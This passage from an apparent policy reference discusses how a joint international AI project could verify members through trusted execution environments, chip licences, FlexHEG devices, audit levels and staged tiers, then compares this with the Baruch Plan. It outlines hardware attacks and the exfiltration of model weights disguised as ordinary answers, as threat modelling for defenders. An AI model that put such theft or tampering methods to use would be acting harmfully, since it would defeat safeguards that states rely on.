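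A larger allowance of chips would still depend on deterrence. Taps and meters can't disable a chip, so the expected loss in the earlier example stays at 48 units unless the state becomes less likely to cheat. If the near certainty of discovery reduced the chance of abuse from 10% to 2%, the expected loss would fall to 9.6 units. Members willing to tolerate a loss of 5 units could then export about half the chips instead of a tenth. But a state that no longer cared about discovery could still expel the inspectors and keep all the chips it had received.

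Model weights are harder to protect, because the tap records a theft without stopping it. Cankaya and colleagues note that the usual format adds about 200 bytes of packaging to each token, so a data centre sending out a million tokens per second would produce about 200 megabytes of outgoing traffic per second. At that rate, an operator who disguised the weights as ordinary answers could send out a terabyte in less than an hour and a half. The inspectors would probably find the false answers when they drew their samples, but by then somebody else would have the model.

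A strict limit on outgoing traffic would help. If the members let only the text itself out, at about 4 bytes per token, the same theft would take almost three days. At a small site that sends out 10,000 tokens per second, it would take more than nine months, and weekly checks would probably expose it long before it finished. A project might therefore let an applicant host the weights at a small, guarded site with a tightly limited connection. This would protect against secret copying while the guards stayed, but not against a government that sent them home and kept the machines with the weights still on them.

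## What would chips built for verification add, and when?

A chip that hid a model's weights, or that stopped working without fresh permission, would reduce the need for guards. Engineers have proposed a protected area on the AI chip, a counter with an expiring licence, and a separate processor that checks agreed rules. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the US think tank Center for a New American Security, found that chipmakers already sell much of what is needed for such functions. iPhones use similar functions to block unauthorised apps, and Google uses them to check that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But commercial versions rarely protect against a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip, and a member state would have physical access to thousands of chips.

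### Running weights that a member cannot copy

A trusted execution environment hides code and data even from the machine's owner. NVIDIA built one into the H100. The company fuses secret keys into each chip at the factory, and the chip checks that its low-level software carries a valid signature before starting. A joint project could use this to lend out a model.

1. The project encrypts the weights and sends them to the member, but keeps the decryption key.
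2. The member's machine sends back a signed report of its identity and the software it is running.
3. The project compares the report with its list of approved chips and software. If they match, it sends the key into the protected area.
4. The chip decrypts the weights there and answers questions. The member sees the answers but never the weights.

This would create a level of privilege between hosted use and a full copy. A hospital in Malaysia could run the model on local machines without sending patient records abroad, and the project would not see its queries. The approved software could block retraining of the model. It could also discard the key at every restart, so the member would need the project's consent to start again.

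The signed reports could also support other claims, for example that a developer ran a particular safety test or left a forbidden dataset out of training. However, they cover only the chips that produce them, so a member could lend its protected machines to the hospital and train a forbidden model on unprotected ones.

Frontier models need many chips working together, and early versions of this protection covered only one. In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* said that the H100's protection worked on single chips and that extending it to several might not be too difficult. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed the limit in April 2026, but relied on earlier work, which also reported that NVIDIA planned to remove the limit in its next generation of chips. NVIDIA has since introduced the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations,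 so the founders should test those products instead of assuming that the H100's limit still applies.

Physical security is a more serious problem. Researchers have defeated some protected environments after getting physical access to the machine. According to *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), the environments then available were not secure against physical attack, and their users had to trust the chip's manufacturer. A cloud customer can often accept these weaknesses, but a joint project would be relying on a member that might want to steal the weights.

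A state that owns the machines is the hardest adversary to defend against, because it can keep the chips for years, practise on spares in a specialised laboratory and order everyone involved to stay silent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that even such a state would find it impractical to dismantle and alter thousands of chips one by one. The paper therefore recommends making chips tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, so that an attack leaves marks an inspector can find.

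That standard suits a limit on how much computing a country does, because a cheat would have to alter a great many chips. It is not enough for model weights, which still need a high value of *p*, the chance that the safeguard prevents the theft, because the state needs to succeed only once, on the machines that hold one copy.

Until *p* is high, the project could lend a less dangerous model. If theft would do 100 units of harm instead of the 1,000 in the earlier example, the expected loss falls from 50 units to 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5, which the members had agreed to tolerate. The project could start with an older model and lend newer ones as the protection improved.

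### Counting computation and letting licences expire

AI chips already record some of their own activity. The H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, memory use, network traffic and power, and engineers could add a limit set by a licence. Adding the limit would be cheap, but NVIDIA designed the counters for debugging, and low-level software can access them. They might satisfy a regulator dealing with a cooperative company, but they are unlikely to satisfy a rival state.

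*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a stronger design, with thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip. Each block controls a piece of circuitry that the chip needs to work.

1. The block generates a random number.
2. The licensing authority signs a licence for that number, which grants an allowance of use.
3. The block checks the signature against a key permanently wired into the chip, then adds the allowance to its balance.
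4. The balance falls as the chip works. At zero, the block stops its piece of circuitry and the chip fails.

The random number prevents the owner from using an old licence twice. Having thousands of blocks also means that disabling one achieves little.

The blocks would take up little room. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives 10,000 blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each. That is at most 400 million in total, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. According to the survey, 40,000 is probably not enough once engineers add protection against attackers who measure the chip's power use or disturb its voltage. Even if each block tripled in size, they would take up only 1.5% of the transistors. Designing and testing those defences is probably a bigger obstacle than finding space for them.

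A reliable counter would prove an upper limit on the work done by the licensed chips. Suppose an applicant has 50,000 of them, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, and each licence allows 30 days of full use. If the members refuse to renew the licences, the most the applicant can still do is

50,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 2.6 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is about a twentieth of the 10²⁷ threshold in Forethought's draft treaty, but more than twice Belfield's figure for GPT-4. The counter doesn't show whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' queries. If the members kept renewing the licences, the applicant could reach 10²⁷ in about 19 months, so the members would also need evidence of what the chips compute, for example from recomputation.

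Licences would help most with chips on an applicant's soil, because they raise *s*, the share of computing power that the project can disable. Assume that *s* is 0.95 and keep the other invented values. If the members detect abuse within two weeks and the last licence runs for two more, then *T* is one month and the expected loss is

0.1 × 20 × [1 + 0.05 × 23] = 4.3 units.

This is within the tolerated 5 units, whereas the loss is 48 units when the project can disable nothing. But if detection takes three months and the licence lasts another month, the loss is 10 units, so fast detection is still needed even with short licences.

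In one less drastic variant, an unlicensed chip slows to 1% of its normal performance. Intel has sold a similar product, in which customers pay to switch on functions already present in the processor. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes another variant, which limits how many AI chips a user can connect to one another. An applicant could then have enough chips to serve its hospitals and universities, but only in groups too small for efficient frontier training. This restriction has the same weakness as the bandwidth limits described earlier.

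A software update could give existing chips a rough version of licensing. CNAS suggests using it as an extra precaution for exports to places where diversion is likely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says it is very unlikely to be secure against a state, but that cameras and other ways of revealing tampering might make it effective. Inspectors would then be needed again, but to check for tampering rather than to work out what every chip had done.

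### FlexHEG: a separate processor that checks agreed rules

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a more ambitious design that *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding to AI chips to support international governance. A "guarantee processor" would sit beside the AI chip inside a protective case. It would monitor the instructions and data going in and out of the chip, compare them with agreed rules, and produce records that outsiders could check. If somebody opened the case, the device would erase its secrets and might permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

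The main advantage is that the members could change the rules without changing the hardware. For example, they could lower a training limit from 10²⁷ to 10²⁶ operations by sending a software update to every device. They would still have to agree on the update, which may be difficult among rivals. Aarne and Petrie discuss requiring approval from several parties and keeping a baseline set of rules as a fallback.

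A FlexHEG could report how much computing went into a model, which data the developer used and under what conditions the model runs. It could also help prove that something did not happen. Suppose a group of chips could have done a million chip-hours of work last month, and the devices' records account for 990,000. If a forbidden training run needs at least 100,000 chip-hours, the remaining 10,000 are too few for one. Ordinary site records could support the same argument, but the operator could falsify them.

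Many of the parts exist. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source designs for security processors, so rival governments could examine them. Other industries already use protective cases. Semiconductor Engineering, a trade publication, describes rules that require payment terminals to have tamper-proof cases and shielded cables, and notes that utility companies have protected their meters for years. But a FlexHEG would have to resist attacks by a national laboratory, not just a thief in a shop, and its case would have to let power, cooling and very fast data connections through.

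Developers demonstrated an early FlexHEG prototype in November 2024, but much research remains. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that nobody has published how much an AI chip would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through another processor.

According to Aarne and Petrie, the case may be the hardest part for rival states to trust. Engineers can check software and processor logic with mathematical proofs, but physical defences are much less suited to such proofs. Governments also have reason to suspect one another's designs. Some have speculated that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and a similar weakness in a metal case might be even harder to spot.

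One solution is for each bloc to build the cases that protect the other's chips, so each would want a case that the other could not open. Another is to put one bloc's case inside the other's. Aarne and Petrie would not have the blocs build each other's guarantee processors, because a hidden flaw could let one bloc shut down the other's chips. They instead suggest the paired processors already described, which might raise the added cost from 5% to 10% of the hardware's price.

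A working FlexHEG would support a much larger quota of chips than an ordinary counter would, since it could check the kind of work as well as the amount. It could also let a member run weights locally, but only if the case was strong enough to prevent theft of the weights. If the case only revealed tampering, the project could expand the member's chip quota but refuse to lend its best model. None of the three designs would help much with research results.

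### How long would development and replacement take?

CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading chip companies could develop adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, CNAS also estimated that the new chips would take a further four years to become widespread. MIRI published estimates covering both design and implementation in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* in November 2024. The last column assumes that serious work begins in December 2026.

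| Estimate | Time needed | Resulting date |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS: hardware security for AI chips | 18 months to 4 years | June 2028 to December 2030 |
| The same, plus 4 years for the chips to spread | 5.5 to 8 years | June 2032 to December 2034 |
| MIRI: licences through software on current chips | 1 to 3 years | December 2027 to December 2029 |
| MIRI: trusted execution environments | 1 to 4 years | December 2027 to December 2030 |
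| MIRI: tamper-proof chips | 1 to 5 years | December 2027 to December 2031 |
| MIRI: FlexHEG | 2 to 5 years | December 2028 to December 2031 |

MIRI's dates look earlier partly because its assumptions are more generous. It assumes political will comparable to the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. MIRI says it has low confidence in most of the figures. It rates all four of its mechanisms in the table as "medium" in feasibility, meaning that fewer than 200 experts could probably make the necessary innovations within a year, though deploying them could then take thousands of people. MIRI published a summary of the paper in March 2026 but did not revise the dates.

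The estimates are also old. If chip companies had begun a full effort when CNAS published its report, they would have finished in mid-2025 in the fastest case, but most of the mechanisms were still at the research stage in 2026. Any delay in starting pushes back every date in the table, so the founders should not count the years since 2024 as progress.

To get companies to start, CNAS recommends that the US government promise them future access to export markets if they build specified security features into their chips. For example, it could relax limits on sales to lower-risk customers in China. Licences could then vary by destination according to a chip's features. This resembles a technology condition, but it offers the reward to the companies that can develop the technology. A foreign buyer would benefit without having to persuade NVIDIA to redesign its chips.

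The project would not always have to wait the extra four years. To lend a model to a member, the project needs enough protected chips to run that model, and it could supply them as soon as the first batch passed its tests. Widespread replacement matters more when members want assurance that a country is not training a forbidden model on any of its chips.

### Would the older chips stop mattering?

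Suppose that from a certain day every new AI chip has the required features, and nobody scraps the older ones. If the world's installed computing power grows *g*-fold a year, the older chips' share after *t* years is

1 ÷ *g*ᵗ.

| Assumed growth per year | Share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 67% | 44% | 20% |
| 2.5-fold | 40% | 16% | 3% |
| 4-fold | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |

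The growth rates are assumptions. The highest matches the rate over the decade when computing power for training frontier models doubled every six months, but the world's total installed computing power may grow more slowly. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, the new chips would dominate well within four years, but if it grows 1.5-fold a year, a fifth of the total would still lack the features after four years.

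Older chips may also provide a large amount of computing power even when their share of the total is small. MIRI's 2024 paper put the number of high-performance AI chips in the world in the low millions. By the round figures used earlier, three million of them could complete ten simultaneous training runs of 10²⁷ operations each in 100 days. They could still do this if their share fell to 16%, and the older stock will probably be much larger by the time secure chips arrive. Better training methods may also make the older chips more dangerous, because developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of ability.

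Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, studied how long five chip designs, starting with NVIDIA's V100, stayed in use for frontier training. The median time from release to last use was 3.9 years, and the range was 2.3 to 4.5 years. This fits the four-year estimate well, but it describes companies that could buy better chips. A state that wanted to train a model in secret would have a reason to keep its older chips running, because they would be the only ones without verification features.

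The members could retrofit this stock or replace it. MIRI's 2024 paper suggests that one version of FlexHEG could be designed and tested in less than two years and then attached to existing chips. The project could also offer applicants new chips in exchange for their old ones. Aarne and Petrie think the rules could probably exempt consumer graphics chips, which would leave far fewer devices to collect. An exchange would still miss any chips the applicant had never declared, so the project would need the trade records and inspections already described.

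### Could governments still require these features?

Governments could require the features fairly easily as long as only a few factories make advanced chips. As of 2023, TSMC of Taiwan dominated production of the most advanced processors, and Samsung and Intel were the only other major producers. The factories also depend on lithography machines from ASML, a Dutch company. CNAS points out that a small number of allied countries could therefore ensure that all cutting-edge AI chips had the features.

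This may not last until 2032. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites sharply different assessments of China's progress. In one, China's chip industry is generations behind in key areas such as advanced lithography, while in another, Chinese chips are approaching the performance of recent Western designs. Belfield wrote in 2025 that most assessments put Chinese self-sufficiency years, if not decades, away. Decades would leave time to develop and spread secure chips, but if self-sufficiency is five years away, China could have its own supply of advanced chips before the new features became widespread elsewhere.

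A requirement could also speed up the change. The survey describes a mathematical model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls backfire by encouraging the rival to innovate. Off-switches might have a similar effect, because a government that could buy only chips that foreigners could disable would have another reason to pay for its own factories, even if the first chips from those factories were worse.

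Concentrated manufacturing matters most when some governments want to impose the features on others. If China joined the project, it could agree to build the features into Chinese chips and let other members inspect its factories, in return for the same access abroad. That would take longer to negotiate and require more inspectors, but it would not depend on Taiwan or the Netherlands keeping their lead. Without such an agreement, secure chips from TSMC would show only what China did with those chips.

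CNAS notes that governments could require the hardware now and leave it unused until they needed it. This would start the four-year replacement period before anyone had negotiated the rules. But buyers would have to accept a dormant off-switch and trust that nobody would activate it without their agreement. NVIDIA's assurance that its chips contain no kill switches suggests it expects many buyers to object.

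## Who decides that a technology is ready, and by what test?

If a membership tier opens only once a technology is ready, the project needs a rule for deciding when that has happened. Existing ratings would not settle this because they use different criteria. A "deployable" rating in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* requires only a working system, while Krawec also considers whether states would have to cooperate, who would want the tool and how long adoption would take. If an accession rule said only that a tier opens "when location verification is deployable", an applicant eager to join and a member reluctant to admit them could each find an expert who agreed with them.

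### Four measures of readiness

The founders could instead set separate standards for whether the method works in a laboratory, which attackers it withstands, how much of the relevant hardware it covers, and how often it leads to false accusations.

The test described earlier from *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) does well in the laboratory. The checker uses the same random seed as the provider, which fixes the model's random choices of words, and scores how far each token in the provider's answer departs from the checker's own choice. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. When the provider had compressed the model's numbers to 4 bits to save money, 300 tokens were enough to tell its answers from honest ones almost perfectly. But these experiments covered wrong settings and simulated bugs, whereas a government hiding a forbidden model would look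 for a deviation that the test detects poorly.

That is why the standard should name an attacker. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* distinguishes three classes:

- Commercial firms want to avoid licence fees or reporting. They mostly attack software, for example by restructuring a job so that a classifier misreads it. Existing defences can deal with such attacks in principle.
- Well-resourced groups outside government can also buy equipment that reads secrets from a chip's power use, or disturbs its voltage at the moment it checks a licence.
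- Governments can open a chip and edit its circuits with an ion beam, though not on thousands of chips. They could do more damage by planting a backdoor in the design, packaging or factory, which would affect a whole production run.

Having hackers attack one sample chip would do little to show whether a backdoor had been added at the factory. To claim that a method withstands governments, the testers would also have to compare randomly chosen chips from the production line with the approved design.

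The members could set a limit on the number of uncovered chips rather than require a percentage of coverage, which can mislead. A method that works on 90% of chips leaves 5,000 uncovered in a country with 50,000 chips, and 50,000 uncovered in a country with 500,000. On the round figures used earlier, a 10²⁷ FLOP training run would take about 16 years on 5,000 chips and 19 months on 50,000. If the members wanted a secret run of that size to take at least five years, the limit would be about 16,000 uncovered chips.

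Coverage also depends on where the chips are housed. Power readings are of little use at sites that also run other heavy computing, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that inspections may be much harder on a military base. An applicant might therefore have to move some of its chips before a method that works elsewhere would work for it.

### What a 1% false-alarm rate would mean

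Suppose that 200 sites all comply with the rules, each gets one verdict a month, and the test wrongly fails an honest site 1% of the time. The members would then make

200 × 0.01 = 2 false accusations a month,

or 24 a year. Only about one month in eight would pass without any. If each site got a verdict every day, the same test would produce 60 false accusations in a 30-day month. Karvonen and colleagues report how well DiFR detects deviations when it wrongly flags 1% of honest batches, which is a reasonable way to compare methods. An accession rule would have to state the rate per site per month, because that determines how many governments receive an accusation.

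If one site cheats and the test catches it in 80% of months, an average month brings 2 false alarms and 0.8 true ones, so only 29% of alarms are true. The members could wait until a site fails a second, independent check before they accuse it. False alarms would then fall to 0.02 a month, or about one every four years, and 97% of confirmed alarms would be true, but the chance of catching the cheat in any given month would fall to 64%.

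The second check helps this much only if its errors are independent of the first check's, and an honest mistake can persist through both. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a bug in Anthropic's service went unnoticed for weeks. It kept the model from choosing the most likely words, and some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. A site with such a bug would fail both checks without having cheated.

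*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests responding to ambiguous findings in stages. The verifier would first ask for clarification, then concentrate its checks on the suspicious site, then use more intrusive methods. Pausing the site's computers would be an emergency measure. How many false alarms the members can tolerate depends on how burdensome these steps are. If each investigation occupied one team for two weeks, two false alarms a month would keep that team busy nearly all year.

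A low false-alarm rate also takes a long time to demonstrate. If 20 honest sites ran the equipment for a year without a false alarm, the members could be 95% confident only that the monthly rate per site was below about 1.2%. To show with the same confidence that 200 sites would have no more than one false accusation a year, they would need about 7,200 site-months of honest operation without a false alarm, or three years at all 200 sites. The founders would have to accept a less certain figure or begin the trial long before they wanted the tier to open.

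The false-alarm rate also depends on what the judge counts as honest. Karvonen and colleagues set the alarm threshold from runs on trusted machines, which can include several types of chip. Allowing more types makes honest results more varied, so small deviations are harder to notice. In one experiment, differences between two generations of NVIDIA chips made it harder to detect a slight change in the model's randomness setting. An applicant with many kinds of chip would want a more generous threshold than a suspicious member would, so the choice is partly political, even though engineers would probably make it.

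### What auditors can promise

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for company audits, which provide a useful scale for how much deception a check can rule out. Its dates for the top two levels assume that significant investment began soon after January 2026, and it describes the costs as very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What it could still miss | Estimated readiness |
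|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Any intentional concealment | Already in use |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud, undisclosed training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Collusion among several parties, compromised hardware supply | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that expert designers have never seen | Possibly late 2027 |

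Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-4 as "treaty-grade" and suggest it may eventually be needed to verify US-China cooperation. A joint project that admitted rivals would probably need it too, because AAL-3 assumes that the monitoring equipment works as intended and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. A government that coordinated a deception could make both assumptions false.

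Late 2027 looks optimistic for the hardware that AAL-4 requires, since the two pilots described earlier cover only one rack and two servers. Brundage and colleagues expect governments to help with AAL-4 audits by providing legitimacy, enforcement and access to secret information. A company audit is also easier in that respect than a treaty check, because in a joint project the government may itself be under suspicion.

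### Who should judge?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a fuller answer than any of the joint-project proposals. Under this draft treaty, which would halt the most dangerous AI development, a technical body would decide whether monitoring was good enough. Factories without feasible monitoring would stop making AI chips until the body declared the monitoring acceptable. If the body found that the available methods could not show what AI hardware was doing, the owners would have to switch the hardware off.

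An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would appoint the head of this technical body, and each council member could veto the body's decisions. Either country could therefore stop it from declaring a method ready or, on a plain reading, from declaring that a method had failed in that country's own data centres. The body would also lead research on better verification, so it would be judging some of its own work.

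A joint project could choose among four kinds of judge, each with its own reasons to declare a method ready too early or too late.

If the existing members vote on whether the technology is ready, they can keep their exclusive privileges by calling for more tests. Some members may prefer an early decision because they sell chips or want a rival's data centres inspected as soon as possible. Under Forethought's voting rules, the United States alone would decide unless the treaty listed readiness among the major decisions.

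A technical secretariat has less to gain from excluding anyone. It might even declare readiness early, since opening more tiers would bring it more inspectors and a larger budget. But the blame would clearly fall on the secretariat if a method it had approved failed, while excessive caution would mainly hurt applicants, who could not easily prove that it was being too careful. It would therefore probably declare readiness too late more often than too early.

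An outside laboratory's incentives depend on who pays it and how. A laboratory paid by a developer has a reason to pass the technology early, while one with an open-ended testing contract has a reason to delay. A government laboratory that found a flaw might pass the method anyway so that its own intelligence service could exploit the flaw. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* proposes a US verification programme in one of the Department of Energy's national laboratories, with NVIDIA brought in through a defence contract. The programme would have plenty of expertise, but a Chinese applicant would be unlikely to accept the laboratory's findings.

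Brundage and colleagues suggest some safeguards. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would fund the audit, and an oversight body could inspect it. At AAL-4, several independently selected teams would work without relying on one another. Lucid's government-funded red team is an early example of such independence.

Members and applicants could also test the method jointly, as American and Soviet scientists did with nuclear monitoring in 1988. Applicants want the method approved early, and many members want it approved late, but each side has a reason to look for real flaws. Members would look for ways to cheat the device, and applicants for ways it could leak their secrets or wrongly indicate a violation. The parties would have to agree on the standard for passing before testing. A claimed attack should count only if the team that found it repeats it on a fresh device in front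 of both sides. The team need not explain how the attack works, so an intelligence agency could take part without revealing its methods.

A joint test is probably the best choice when the attacker may be a government, because neither side would trust the other's laboratory. But a joint test would be slow and expensive, and the secretariat could test the technology well enough for hosted use.

### An illustrative sequence of four tiers

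The following sequence is this reference's own construction, not a published proposal, and the numbers in it are examples.

| Tier and privilege | Claim to check | Test of readiness | Judge | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hosted access, on declarations | The applicant has declared its users, large data centres and cloud rentals | Declarations match providers' records; a drill cuts off one state's users within a day without affecting others | Secretariat | Every 6 months |
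| 2. Computing power, on location checks and inspections | Declared chips are where the applicant says, and few are missing | A test team secretly moves 100 chips abroad, and the checks find at least 95 within a month | Two laboratories, one chosen by members and one by applicants | Every 12 months |
| 3. Selected research, on tested recomputation | Monitored data centres run only declared, permitted work | Attackers hide 100 small stand-ins for forbidden training jobs, and inspectors find at least 95 within two weeks | Joint test; the secretariat only counts the results | Every 6 months |
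| 4. Weights, only inside hardware that prevents copying | Nobody can extract a usable copy | Government-level attackers keep the machines for a year and fail to extract a test model | Joint test, then a members' vote | Every 3 months, and before each new model |

For tiers 2 and 3, the method would also have to run at 20 honest sites for a year without a false alarm that survived a second check. In tier 1, the named attacker would be a company that hides its owners; in tier 2, a well-funded smuggling network; and in the last two tiers, a government. A tier 2 member could start with a small quota of chips, because a government might defeat checks tested only against smugglers.

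Recomputation is a condition for sharing research because it can help to show whether monitored data centres are using the results in a forbidden training run. It can't show who has read a paper, so Tier 3 should include only findings that are dangerous mainly in combination with a large amount of computing power. A method for removing a model's safeguards would be excluded, because a reader could apply it on a few chips.

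The test for tier 4 is the least satisfactory. Earlier, the members needed safeguards that stop 95% of attempts to steal the weights. To be 95% confident of this from testing alone, they would have to see 59 independent attempts fail, because

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05.

Attempts to defeat a device are not independent, since the teams read the same papers and buy the same equipment. Attackers will also know more next year than they do now. A test can therefore show more easily that a device is unsafe than that it is safe. Because the project can't take back model weights once it has shared them, it could reasonably let members vote after a successful test and lend an old model first.

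The reviews need a default rule for when nobody acts. In the first two tiers, access could continue until a review found a problem, because the project could stop the service or further deliveries later. In the last two, approval could lapse unless the judge renewed it. This would protect research and weights better, but a reluctant member could end a privilege by delaying the review.

### What happens when a method fails?

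Suppose all four tiers have been open for two years when a university team extracts the secret signing key from a widely used AI chip. Researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, Intel's trusted execution environment, with attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recounts. With the stolen key, a state could forge answers to location checks and the signed report that the project relies on when it releases a model's decryption key. One flaw would therefore undermine both tier 2 and tier 4.

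Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that list the assumptions behind them and lose their status automatically when an assumption fails. In this case, the certificates for tiers 2 and 4 would both have listed the secrecy of the signing key as an assumption. The secretariat could have suspended them the same day without accusing anyone of cheating.

| Privilege | What the project suspends | What it cannot recover | Interim check |
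|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Nothing | Answers already given | The usual checks on users |
| Computing power | New deliveries of the affected chips | Chips already delivered, unless it can disable them | Inspectors check 300 random chips at each site within 30 days, then monthly |
| Selected research | New releases, until engineers confirm that recomputation does not rely on the affected key | Results that members have already read | Network taps, and recomputation on machines of another type |
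| Model weights | Decryption keys for the affected chips | Any copy made before the discovery | Inspectors confirm that the machines are off, and users move to a hosted model |

The members could not know whether a state had found the flaw first. If one had, it might have copied the weights a year earlier, and no inspection would reliably find the copy. The project should therefore assume that the model has leaked, even if every member has behaved perfectly, and start repairing the software the model is most likely to attack.

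Members that want to keep others out would also have a reason to exaggerate a flaw, so the team should have to repeat the attack in front of both sides, as in the joint test. The secretariat could suspend access immediately while this happened. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could make some urgent changes alone, such as lowering a training limit, but they would expire after 30 days unless the council approved them. The project could apply the same 30-day limit to a suspension of new chip deliveries. A suspension of access to model weights should last until the hardware passes a new test, since restoring access by default could allow the weights to be copied again.

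The draft treaty's stricter remedy is to switch off any AI hardware whose use nobody can verify. This makes sense in an agreement meant to halt AI development, but in a joint project it would punish hospitals and universities for a fault in a chip they did not design. The members could reserve shutdowns for sites that refuse the interim inspections. Auditors in other industries draw adverse conclusions when a client refuses access without a good reason, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI auditors do the same.

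A software update may repair the flaw within weeks. But if the flaw is in cryptography built into the chip's circuits, the owner may have to replace the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, for this limitation. In that case, the suspension could last until a factory delivers chips with a new design. Because the suspended member would have broken no rule, the project could guarantee it both hosted use in the meantime and priority for the replacement chips.

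## What happened when nuclear agreements waited for the means to check them?

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it offered to give them up in stages as international control took effect. Bernard Baruch, President Truman's appointee to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity and license and inspect the rest. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the text of his speech published by Atomic Archive, makes giving up the bombs conditional on an "adequate system for control" being in "effective operation".

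| Point in the process | What other countries would accept | What the United States would give |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Discussion of the plan | Enough information to understand it |
| Treaty ratified, Authority created | The Authority's powers | Further information that the Authority needed for its work |
| Early operation | A survey of uranium and thorium, then control of the supplies | National control of its own activities, as far as each stage required |
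| Full operation | Inspection, and punishment that no country could veto | An end to bomb production, disposal of existing bombs, and full production know-how |

The charter was supposed to set the stages or the rules for moving between them, but the American proposals gave no date for ending bomb production. An earlier US study, the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), had envisaged at least four points at which the country would release information. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a history written for Congress, reports that the scientists and managers who drafted that study had not wanted to spell out the stages, because doing so would imply distrust, but the committee above them insisted. Vannevar Bush, a member of the committee, argued that giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviet Union stronger, because it had kept large armies while the United States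 had sent most of its soldiers home.

The plan also lacked a measurable test of readiness. The majority on the UN commission said countries should eliminate their bombs at the stage that would "clearly signify to the world" that the safeguards protected everyone. They wanted the commission to decide when each stage was complete. The Soviet Union could usually count on only one of the other 11 members, Poland, for support. A Soviet scientific adviser, Dmitri Skobeltsyn, expected any controlling organisation to be American in practice.

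### The Soviet objection

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first outlaw atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six, according to the press report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. A second agreement would then establish control, though Wu notes that the Soviet Union itself acknowledged that nobody could guarantee it. Under either plan, one side would have to give up its main advantage before it knew whether the other would keep its commitments.

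The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the United States should be free to keep making bombs through most of the transition. Some Americans shared this concern, including Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, whose criticism Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. Wallace said the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, the secrecy of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. Under the plan, it would have to show both at the start, and the United States could then decide whether to continue. Meanwhile, the American stockpile grew from 13 bombs at the end of 1947 to 50 in 1948.

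The commission approved a report based on Baruch's proposals on 30 December 1946, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, so the vote did not decide whether it would take effect. Talks continued until November 1949. By then there was no longer any question of when the American monopoly would end, because the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb on 29 August.

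### Did the staging or the distrust sink it?

Historians disagree about how much the staging mattered. Wu argues that the stages may have begun as a procedural matter but soon became a dispute about when the United States would stop being the only nuclear power. She cites the historian Bernhard Bechhoefer, who thought the question of when to eliminate the bombs was perhaps the deepest division between the two sides. She also criticises the American negotiators for relying too much on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. In this account, a better schedule might have helped. But American officials did not consider concessions on staged implementation, according to a history of the period by OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office.

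Others doubt that any schedule would have worked. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, an analysis of documents from Stalin's files, shows that he approved a Soviet proposal for permanent international control in November 1946. But it interprets his approval as an attempt to deprive Washington of political advantage, and calls it doubtful that he thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb.

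Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Many American officials also preferred to keep the bomb. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have revealed targets it could use if it decided to attack the Soviet programme. Reordering the stages could not have fully removed that problem.

The second view seems stronger, mainly because Stalin's bomb programme is better evidence of his intentions than anything his diplomats said. The staging still did harm by giving the Soviet government a reasonable public argument for refusing. Missing technology played a smaller part. The commission's scientific committee reported in autumn 1946 that it had found no scientific reason to think effective control was impossible. The plan needed an institution that both sides trusted, and better instruments would not have created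 one.

### Banning the tests that governments could detect

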